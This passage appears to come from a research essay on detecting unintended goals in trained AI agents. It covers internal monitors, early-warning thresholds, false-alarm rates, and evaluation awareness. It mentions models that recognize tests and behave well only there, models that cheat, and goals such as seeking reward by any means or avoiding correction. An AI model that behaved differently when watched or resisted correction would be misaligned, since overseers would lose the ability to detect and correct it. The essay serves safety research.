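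Evaluation awareness suits this design better than a goal does, because whether a prompt belongs to a test varies from one prompt to the next. Casual and formal prompts, each including both tests and real requests, could replace the mazes. The experiment would measure a behaviour with consequences, such as how often the model cheats, since steering can make a model write about tests without otherwise changing what it does.

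The biggest limitation is that researchers have to suspect a goal before they can test for it. They could test a list of commonly suspected goals, such as earning reward by any means or avoiding correction, but would miss any goal not on it. A negative result would also be weak evidence that a goal is absent. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is too slow for many practical uses, but it shows that a system can use information that no simple readout would find.

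Researchers running such an experiment could also calculate dimension from the same recordings, with almost no extra work, and check whether it improves predictions that already use the readouts and the training loss. This would be a fair test of the original proposal, especially if they also measured dimension on ordinary levels or text, because a developer with no particular suspicion would have to rely on those.

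### Early warnings and false alarms

Researchers can use the matched runs to define success in advance. They would choose a threshold on one set of runs, such as a certain rise in transfer accuracy relative to the control variable, and apply it unchanged to new runs. An alarm would count as an early warning if it came before the agent started to pursue the unintended goal in mazes that separate the goals, and as a false alarm if the agent never did so. If the agent changed its behaviour first, the test would have failed, even if an alarm came later.

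By this standard, the early minimum in effective rank that Billa reported is not useful, because it occurs whether or not the model gains the ability. Timing can also mislead if researchers measure activity more often than behaviour. Suppose they record activity every 1,000 steps and test behaviour every 10,000. If both change at step 1,000, the change in activity will seem to come 9,000 steps before the change in behaviour.

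Nghiem and colleagues ran their monitor and checked behaviour at the same intervals, and the monitor gave little advance notice. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it triggered before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. They recommend it mainly for deciding when to run behavioural tests, which take more resources.

Their results also show why researchers should count false alarms by run as well as by checkpoint. The monitor flagged five checkpoints whose behaviour was still safe, but all five came from runs that later became dangerous, so these false alarms correctly warned of how the models would behave after more training.

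An internal alarm must add something to the behavioural test, because a developer who has mazes that separate the goals can watch where the mouse goes. The alarm could warn earlier or use fewer resources. It could also help with a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them, although Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on such a model.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 fine-tuning runs produce an unintended goal, and that a test catches 80% of these while raising a false alarm in 10% of the others. It would give 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. That could be enough to justify an afternoon of behavioural testing, but probably not abandoning an expensive training run.
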